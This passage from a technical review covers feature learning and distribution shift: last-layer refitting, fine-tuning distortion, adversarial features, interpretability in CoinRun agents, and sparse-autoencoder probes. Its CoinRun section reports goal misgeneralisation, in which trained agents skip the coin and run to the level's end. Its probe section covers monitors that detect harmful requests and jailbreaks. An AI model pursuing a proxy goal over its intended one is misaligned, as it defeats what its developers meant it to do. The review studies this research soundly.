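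The method also needs labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so somebody must first identify the shortcut. It therefore doesn't solve domain generalisation.

### What robust training adds to the features

If refitting the last layer can match group DRO, group DRO may mostly improve the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method they tried beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already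 close to optimal.

The choice of pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer for Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, against 92.9% when they also trained the representation on Waterbirds. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94% without training the representation on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in that larger version of ImageNet, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

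On CelebA, the best network trained on its photographs reached 92.2%, compared with 88.3% for the best network that was not. Training on the new data also improved the features for satellite images and chest X-rays, which look much less like ImageNet images. But on the chest X-rays, refitting the last layer often brought little improvement, so the pattern of good features with bad last-layer weights does not always hold.

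These experiments also show that robust predictions don't require an invariant representation. In one Waterbirds network trained with ERM, a linear classifier could tell land from water backgrounds with 91.4% accuracy in the worst group. Φ therefore still contained information about the background, and only the last layer had to not use it. Methods designed to remove the background from Φ go further than this task requires.

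### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Training every layer of a pretrained network can reduce its accuracy on new data, even when the pretrained features are good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their explanation starts from a linear network, where the prediction is a last-layer weight times a learned feature.

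Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the network predicts

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the network gives the right answer for every input if v is 2. In the new training data, x₂ is always zero. If the researcher freezes b₁ and b₂, training only v still raises it to 2, and the network is right for every value of x₂.

Now suppose the researcher trains all three weights, starting with v at 0. Because x₂ is always zero in training, the gradient for b₂ is zero too, and b₂ stays at 1. Both v and b₁ grow until their product is 2, and with very small steps they stop at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The network then predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong once x₂ varies. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the weight on x₂ equals v, which never exceeds 1.25.

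The remedy is to train the last layer alone first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the first step sets v to 2, which brings the error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning can still improve them, but it needs to change them less because the last layer already fits.

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on six training sets and ten shifted test sets.

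| Procedure | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The largest difference between fine-tuning and training only the last layer came from networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for training only the last layer. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

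The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift, and the results changed as expected when either was missing. Fine-tuning did better on shifted animal photographs when the pretrained network was weaker (71% to 66%), and on a test set collected to closely resemble the training data (92.3% to 82.7%).

The evidence for the mechanism is less striking than the accuracy results. According to the theory, fine-tuning should change the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. On one dataset, the average change was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, a difference of only about a tenth. The two-step procedure changed both sets of features roughly a twentieth as much, which fits the theory better.

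### Robust in the adversarial sense

Another line of research uses "robust feature" for a different property. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as useful if it is correlated with the label y, which is 1 or −1:

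E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

For example, if y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, its average under attack is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. This definition involves small changes to images from a single distribution, not a comparison between environments. A grass detector that no small change could fool would therefore be robust in the adversarial sense but still spurious.

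Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn useful features that people can't see. They altered images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they would change a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". The training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance.

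In that version they chose the wrong class at random, so traces of visible features could have contributed a little. In a harsher version, they labelled every dog as a cat and gave every other class one fixed wrong label, so a model that relied on visible features would misclassify ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 43.7%.

Some features can therefore generalise to new images even if people can't recognise them. But the new images came from the same distribution as the originals, so the experiment doesn't show that these features would also generalise to images from a different camera or country.

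Later work disputes how much non-robust features explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for causes other than non-robust features.

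Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features by minimising the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that the resulting features transferred better on average than those of standard networks across 12 image classification tasks. With frozen features, adversarially trained networks averaged 73.6% accuracy and standard ones 68.5%. With full fine-tuning, the averages were 87.3% and 86.6%.

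The gain with frozen features varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, but by less than half a point on several other tasks. The best strength of adversarial training varied at least tenfold between datasets, so Salman and colleagues chose it separately for each one. They suspect that strong adversarial training suits tasks with coarse differences between classes and removes the fine detail that other tasks need. When they reduced all the images to CIFAR's low resolution, the datasets behaved much more alike, which supports this explanation.

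Adversarial training thus imposes an invariance without needing several environments, because a person decides in advance which changes shouldn't matter. The results show that this can make features more useful for new tasks, but not that it removes shortcuts such as pasture. The researchers had labelled data from every new task, so they could fit a last layer to whichever features worked there, including shortcuts.

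### Learning more features before filtering them

An invariance objective can keep only features that the network has already learned. Rich feature learning therefore splits training into two phases. The network first learns as many predictive features as possible, including spurious ones. An objective such as V-REx, which penalises differences in error between environments, is then used to choose among them.

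*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* examines two earlier methods for learning rich features, Bonsai and FeAT, and proposes a third called DOREEN. FeAT trains in rounds, each using the examples the previous network got wrong to find new features. If the first network gets every training example right, as a large network easily can, there are no such examples, and the paper proves that FeAT then learns no features beyond those ERM learns. Bonsai failed for a similar reason on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour always matched the label.

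DOREEN instead trains several networks and joins their features, with a penalty for features that repeat one another. It measures repetition with the determinant of a table of similarities. For two features with similarity k, the determinant is

1 − k²

which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. Training favours large values, both within each network and between networks.

The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, how strong a penalty is enough to make a second network learn something new. Suppose a feature counts as informative if it can bring the loss down to 0.5 on its own, and the first network's features together bring it down to 0.3. Any penalty above 0.2, the difference between the two, ensures that learning a new informative feature gives a lower total loss than repeating the old ones. The proof treats two features as either identical or completely different,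 which real features rarely are.

A richer representation doesn't determine which features are reliable, because the second phase still can't rule out a shortcut that works equally well in every training environment. Extra features can also do harm without being spurious. The paper discusses feature contamination, in which features unrelated to the label mix with invariant ones and weaken their contribution, but it leaves open how contamination interacts with the richness of the representation.

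The results of Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the first phase matters less for strong pretrained networks, which usually already contain the needed features. It seems more useful where features are missing, as with the images of digits placed above cars and trucks.

### Invariance, breadth or resemblance

Good transfer has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

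| Explanation | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Φ leaves out features whose relation to the label changes | A probe can still read those features from Φ |
| Breadth | Φ contains many features, and a new last layer selects the useful ones | A new last layer fails even with suitable labelled data |
| Resemblance | The pretraining data included examples much like the test data | Transfer is just as good to unfamiliar kinds of data |

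The Waterbirds result is evidence against the first explanation, because the background could still be read from Φ. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, because pretraining on 22,000 classes both produced a wide range of features and included many of the same bird species.

Larger comparisons also have difficulty separating general features from exposure to similar images in training. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers on frozen features as a baseline in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 80% on ImageNet photographs and 29% on pencil sketches of the same classes. DINOv2, which had much broader pretraining, scored 83% and 62%. Its features may be more general, or the model may have seen more drawings.

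Teterwak and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities for CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. They took a recent method that fine-tunes CLIP on several domains and tested it on held-out domains from five DomainBed datasets. For each test image they computed two scores:

- Its similarity to the closest image in a web collection of 400 million.
- Its alignment, meaning how closely CLIP's representation of the image matched its representation of the correct label, written as a caption such as "a photo of a bird". They measured this before fine-tuning.

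Similarity to a pretraining image predicted CLIP's accuracy only weakly, while alignment predicted it very well. Accuracy was close to zero for the least aligned images and nearly perfect for the most aligned. Similar images in the pretraining data were therefore not enough; CLIP also had to learn to connect them with the right label.

Alignment comes close to measuring whether CLIP could already recognise the image, so we would expect it to predict success. Fine-tuning on the training domains seldom helped with images that CLIP had not already learned, which is a more informative finding. Some of these images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and therefore hard for any method.

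Teterwak and colleagues then split the five datasets by alignment. On well-aligned images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain itself. On poorly aligned images, all the methods did badly, and CLIPood, a leading recent method, did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Higher benchmark scores may therefore owe more to pretraining than to better ways of learning from several domains. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes a similar shift from trying to learn general features from the training domains to mainly trying to preserve what the pretrained model already knows.

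Resemblance between the pretraining data and the target data doesn't explain every case of transfer. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model for tabular data, pretrained only on the MNIST digits, did well on unrelated datasets. The researchers then pretrained 88 models, each on a different dataset, and tested them on 107 others. Models did no better on datasets from the same field as their pretraining data than on datasets from other fields. These models infer answers from labelled examples supplied at test time, so they may be transferring a general procedure for learning from examples, and the result may not apply to image features.

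Even broad pretraining can be of little help when the inputs themselves change. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) tests models on satellite images recorded in different bands, or ranges of wavelength. When the training and test bands matched, the best model averaged 61.3 out of 100, and DINOv2, which was not built for satellite images, averaged 61.0. When the bands did not overlap, the best average was 22.8, achieved by a model pretrained specifically for satellite images.

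## Training diversity and interpretable features in a game-playing agent

Transfer experiments measure how useful a network's features are, but not whether people can recognise them. Researchers can study both with a video game, because a program can generate any number of training levels and anyone can see what is on the screen. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones and had more features that people could make sense of.

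*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting obstacles such as enemies and buzzsaws. A program generates each level from a random seed. The agent is a neural network that chooses the character's moves. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the only reward is for reaching the coin.

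### Finding and naming features

The network receives a picture of the screen and has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value function estimates how likely the agent is to complete the level, with a small discount for time. Hilton and colleagues studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the picture. Interpretable features were much harder to find in the other four.

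1. Let the agent play and sample a few thousand screens.
2. For each screen, calculate how much each activation in the layer contributed to the value estimate. This is called attribution.
3. Summarise the contributions of the layer's 32 detectors by a few directions, each a weighted combination of detectors.
4. Look at the patches of screen that activate each direction most strongly, and name what they have in common.

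For the second step, let A(x) be the layer's activations for screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is F(A(x)). The attribution is

A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

with a separate multiplication for each activation. The integral scales the activations up from zero to their actual size and averages how sensitive the value estimate is to each one along the way. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for a layer of zeros. Suppose the estimate were 0.5 + 0.2c − 0.1b, where c is the activation of a coin detector and b that of a buzzsaw detector. With c = 2 and b = 1, the coin contributes 0.4 and the buzzsaw −0.1, which accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

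Hilton and colleagues found directions for coins, buzzsaws, moving enemies and the ends of platforms, among other things. Some labels were incomplete. For example, one coin feature also responded to a speed indicator in the corner of the screen when the agent was running right at full speed.

### Removing a feature

If a direction v really detects buzzsaws, then an agent without it should run into more of them. To test this, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer with the matrix

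P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which deletes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They did the same for a feature that detects enemies moving left, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Without buzzsaw feature | Without left-moving enemy feature |
|---|---|---|---|
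| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures expected from the feature's label. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, which is unsurprising because enemies can change direction.

The buzzsaw feature is only part of how the network detects buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature caused only about 39% of the extra failures that making buzzsaws invisible did. Repeated edits raised this share to about 50% at most without harming the agent's other abilities.

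### From 100 levels to 100,000

Hilton and colleagues then varied the number of training levels across seven values, training two agents at each. Two researchers independently scored eight features per agent without seeing how many levels it had trained on. They judged how consistently each feature focused on the same objects, and whether its effect on the value function made sense. Scores such as 8.75% imply a finer scale than yes or no, since eight yes-or-no judgements could only give multiples of 12.5%.

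| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Interpretable share, average | Lowest and highest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so differences on unseen levels reflect generalisation rather than basic competence. In the agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorised how long each level takes. The features behind that estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

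Success and interpretability both rose overall with the number of training levels, but at different rates. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success rose by 11 points while the interpretable share of features fell slightly. Between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, success rose by 9 points and the interpretable share by 50. An agent could complete 90% of new levels even when raters could make sense of only about a third of its features.

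The scores are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the two researchers gave scores of 52.5% and 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was subjective and that the raters were not fully blind, since a smooth value estimate suggests that an agent was trained on few levels. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias, and they describe the results as "primarily illustrative". Still, the difference between 14% and 84% is so large that these flaws probably don't explain all of it.

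### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at any level of abstraction if and only if its training data are diverse enough at that level. They regard the hypothesis as "highly unproven". Few later studies seem to have tested it directly, so most of the evidence on each step of the argument comes from studies with other aims.

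The argument starts from the claim that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. The scoring method partly builds this in. A feature that responded only to one background object in one level could be easy to describe and check, but it would score lower because background objects shouldn't affect the value estimate. The scores therefore measure both whether a feature is recognisable and whether it is relevant to the game. Relevance alone should produce some link between the scores and success on new levels.

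The argument also assumes that networks learn general features only when diverse data make memorising a poor strategy. There is good evidence that networks can memorise when the data have too little diversity. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several in most games. When the levels came in a random order instead, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

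The word "only" is harder to defend. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained language models to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The model received one complete example made of arbitrary tokens, then the first two tokens of another, and had to supply the third. They looked for an internal code that represents a token's role, A or B, regardless of which token fills it. They replaced the code for one role with the code for the other and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer.

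The answer almost never switched in models trained on 200 examples, which also failed on new problems, and always switched in those trained on 100,000. But models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens solved new problems while switching just 5% of the time, so they generalised without relying much on this code. The switching rate rose sharply when Li and Webb continued training well beyond that point, so longer training can partly replace diversity. A network can also generalise before it develops the mechanism that researchers would recognise.

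Under the hypothesis, whether features at a given level of abstraction are interpretable also depends on the diversity of the training data at that level. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules of movement. As the hypothesis predicts, Hilton and colleagues found object detectors in the middle of the network, apparently memorised combinations of colours in earlier layers, and hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects in later ones. The architecture also contributed, since using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object detectors in one layer, where they were easier to find.

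Hilton and colleagues tested this part of the hypothesis more directly by retraining the network with randomly generated images for the objects and, separately, with added noise, hoping to make low-level features clearer. Neither change noticeably improved the pictures they generated to show what activates each detector. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires, because an agent trained with these changes could still play well by spotting a few small arrangements of pixels. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since one could explain any failure by saying that the added variety didn't matter for the task.

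Results from robots are also mixed. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated robots with and without random changes in the appearance of the scene. The changes made the robots more robust to new visual disturbances, but in some conditions, robots trained this way failed with the simulator's much plainer default appearance. Their representations were also more "entangled", meaning that inputs from different groups were more mixed together. Entanglement does not measure whether people can interpret the features, so this result does not settle the question.

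### When diverse data leave features unclear

The "if" half of the hypothesis is weaker, and Hilton and colleagues don't intend it strictly. They note that a feature must also be relevant to the task. Non-robust features are another reason to doubt that general features are always interpretable, because they help classify new images although people can't see them.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that individual units were no easier to interpret in networks trained on 400 million images than in those trained on one million. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about nine networks. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, compared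 with 50% for guessing.

This is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis. One million varied photographs may already be diverse enough, just as CoinRun scores stopped rising after 30,000 levels. Also, Zimmermann and colleagues tested single units, while Hilton and colleagues tested combinations of units chosen for their effect on the value estimate.

*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), which studies CoinRun itself, is more of a problem. Filan trained networks to predict the game's reward from two successive screens, using about 900,000 pairs. The distance from the character to the coin is an obvious feature for this task. For screens with the coin in view, guessing the average distance gave a mean squared error of 1.83, and the best linear probe of the main network reduced it only to 0.86.

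Filan then edited 16 pairs of screens in which the character reaches the coin, which is worth a reward of 10. The network's average prediction was 9.7 for the originals, but 0.15 for versions in which the character jumped up to a coin above it. Filan didn't vary the number of levels. The unedited game always presents the coin in similar surroundings, so it may lack the diversity that would force a network to measure distance.

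### The coin that never moved

In every ordinary CoinRun level, the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

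Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the rate at which they collect it needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even this small difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Several members of Langosco's team also tested the published version of the network in which Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature. On levels with moved coins, it too ran past any coin that wasn't in its path. These levels used a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. Having a recognisable coin detector was therefore not enough to make the agent pursue coins, even though it completes over 99% of new levels.

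Hilton and colleagues had themselves given a reason to be cautious about such features. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same estimates in training but different estimates once the coin is moved.

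Langosco and colleagues checked how their agent had resolved this ambiguity. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy did not match the value estimate, which was highest just before the end wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. A correct explanation of the value function can therefore fail to describe what the agent will do.

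### Which kind of variety helps

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in mazes, where an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

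The theorem behind invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also requires diverse training environments, which must differ in enough independent ways to expose the spurious features. This resembles the diversity hypothesis only to a limited extent, because 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels are all examples from one environment. The coin is beside the wall in every level, so splitting the levels into groups would not help IRM either. An agent trained on more levels learns to handle new layouts, but the levels contain no information about which of the two goals is correct.

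Moving some coins supplies that information, and ordinary training can use it even if the changed levels aren't labelled. This works because the coin always determines the reward, so an agent that goes for it loses no reward on the ordinary levels. IRM was designed for harder cases such as Colored MNIST, where the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might reduce goal misgeneralisation, but they did not test this.

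IRM's theorem guarantees invariance in linear problems under an exact condition, whereas the diversity hypothesis predicts that people will be able to interpret features. Hilton and colleagues leave open how to measure whether data are "diverse enough".

More variety in training can sometimes keep a model from relying on a shortcut, even if the shortcut still works on every training example. In another of Li and Webb's experiments, each token appeared in only one role during training, so a model could succeed by memorising which tokens were A and which were B. Models trained with 100 tokens failed when the roles were reversed, but those trained with larger vocabularies succeeded, probably because memorising every token's role becomes harder as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays the same. In CoinRun, "run to the right" is no harder to learn from 100,000 levels than from 100, so adding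 more ordinary levels doesn't discourage the shortcut in the same way.

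## Tests of interpretable features on shifted data

The diversity hypothesis concerns whole networks and the share of their features that people can interpret. A more direct test of whether interpretable features generalise is to pick particular ones and measure them on data from another source. Most of these tests use language models, where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of candidate features with short descriptions. They usually compare these features with an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations at once and is much harder to interpret.

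### The common design

Most of the tests follow the same steps.

1. Collect texts with and without some property, and record a language model's activations for each.
2. Find the SAE features whose average activity differs most between the two groups, and fit a logistic regression to those few features. Train a linear probe on the raw activations.
3. Apply both classifiers, unchanged, to texts from a different source.

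The usual metric is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

A low score on the new data can have three causes, each with its own remedy.

| Failure | What happens on the new data | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The feature changes meaning | The same direction in the network responds to something else, or stops responding | Look at what activates it in the new data |
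| The search picks the wrong feature | A better feature exists, but the training data favoured another | Search again with labels from the new data |
| The readout is wrong | The activations still contain the information, but the classifier combines it badly | Keep the activations and change the classifier |

### Sparse probes against linear probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the largest comparison, with 113 classification tasks on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Eight of the tasks also had a shifted test set of 300 examples. Two sets contain harder tests of grammar and logical inference, three contain translated text, and three alter the names of historical figures or replace them with those of cartoon characters. The linear probe beat the SAE probe on most of the eight sets. With so few examples, differences of one or two hundredths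 of AUC could easily be chance, but some of the SAE probes fell by much more.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the cause in three tasks on which the SAE probes did badly. They had another language model rank each task's top eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to shifted data, so spurious features were not the main problem.

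One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on English and did not respond to French. The description fitted the English examples but was too broad, because the feature detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

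In a similar test at Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected SAE features to have an advantage, reasoning that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up subtle spurious cues. Their task was to detect harmful requests to a chat model. The shifted data came from other collections of prompts and included new jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's refusals) and harmless tasks that quote harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals.

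The linear probe scored 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes with about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse under the shift, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This is partly because an SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than usual on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data.

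Smith and colleagues also note that an SAE may represent spurious cues just as well as relevant ones. In an early version of their data, one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before training either probe, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a punctuation feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but they could also find it by examining what activated an ordinary probe. In both cases the feature's description helped people notice a shortcut, which is useful even if the feature does not generalise.

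### Good features that the search misses

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a more abstract property, whether a question is answerable. They searched 131,000 SAE features of Gemma 2, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. They then tested the best single features on four other datasets:

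- IDK, with questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value.
- Questions about the age of a named person, who may or may not be a celebrity.

On SQuAD, the best sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were about 80% accurate and the linear probe about 90%. Neither was consistently better on the other datasets. In the later of the two layers tested, both did well on the equations. A few SAE features matched the probe on IDK and also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did poorly. The SAE features did badly on BoolQ.

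In the earlier layer, the features chosen on SQuAD generalised worse. But a closer search found other features in that layer that worked well for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, so the usual procedure of choosing features on one dataset had missed good ones. Using more of the features chosen on SQuAD raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than using the best single feature.

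This result doesn't show that one feature represents answerability everywhere, since different datasets may need different features. The highest-scoring of 131,000 candidates will also usually look somewhat better than it is. Finding the better features required labels from the new datasets. A developer without those labels would need another way to choose, such as looking for features that work across several training datasets.

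The choice of training dataset also matters. When Heindrich and colleagues searched for features on BoolQ instead, the results were often considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can lack an answer.

### Studies that favour SAE features

Olson and colleagues report that SAE features improve generalisation in vision models. They trained SAEs on the outputs of three image networks for ImageNet photographs, then compared a linear classifier fitted to all the SAE features with one fitted to the original outputs. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) without and with the SAE.

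| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Art and cartoons | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The SAE features did better in only five of the twelve comparisons on shifted data, and the average over the four shifted sets fell for all three networks. For DINOv2, the average fell from 67.6% to 66.7% because the loss on art and cartoons outweighed the gains on the other three sets. The improvements on new photographs are about as large as those on familiar ones, so they may only reflect a better fit to ImageNet. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have raised the baseline scores.

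Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for language models in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each SAE feature's activity over the whole text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on all the features. On toxic comments in several languages, this method reached higher peak scores than a linear probe. A classifier trained on English still had an F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) 15–20% lower in other languages than one trained in the target language. The method's results also varied so much that a classifier with only 10 to 50 selected SAE features did better on average.

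Gallifant and colleagues also tested transfer between models. SAE features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model predicted whether a 9-billion-parameter model would answer a question correctly, nearly as well as the larger model's own features did. But the researchers trained this predictor on the larger model's results, so it may mainly have learned which questions are difficult. The F1 score was above 80% when the question came with the correct passage, and about 20% lower when the passage was missing or altered.

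In these experiments, the linear probe used only the last token of each text, while the SAE classifier used every token. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this kind of difference matters, but only on unshifted data. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines in 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used the whole text.

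*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), which includes tests under distribution shift, likewise found that SAE probes beat raw-activation probes when the SAE probes took the highest value over the text. It also found that giving the language model a prompt about the task before recording its activations improved the raw-activation probe, especially when training data were scarce or the test data had shifted.

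| Study | Network | SAE features used | Baseline | Result on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | A selection, at the last token | Tuned linear probe | Baseline usually better |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Up to 50 | Linear probe | Baseline better |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Gemma 2, chat version | Usually one | Linear probe | Mixed |
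| Gallifant and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | All, over the whole text | Linear probe at the last token | Higher peaks with the SAE, but less consistent |
| Olson and colleagues | Three image networks | All | Linear classifier without extensive tuning | SAE better in 5 of 12 cases |

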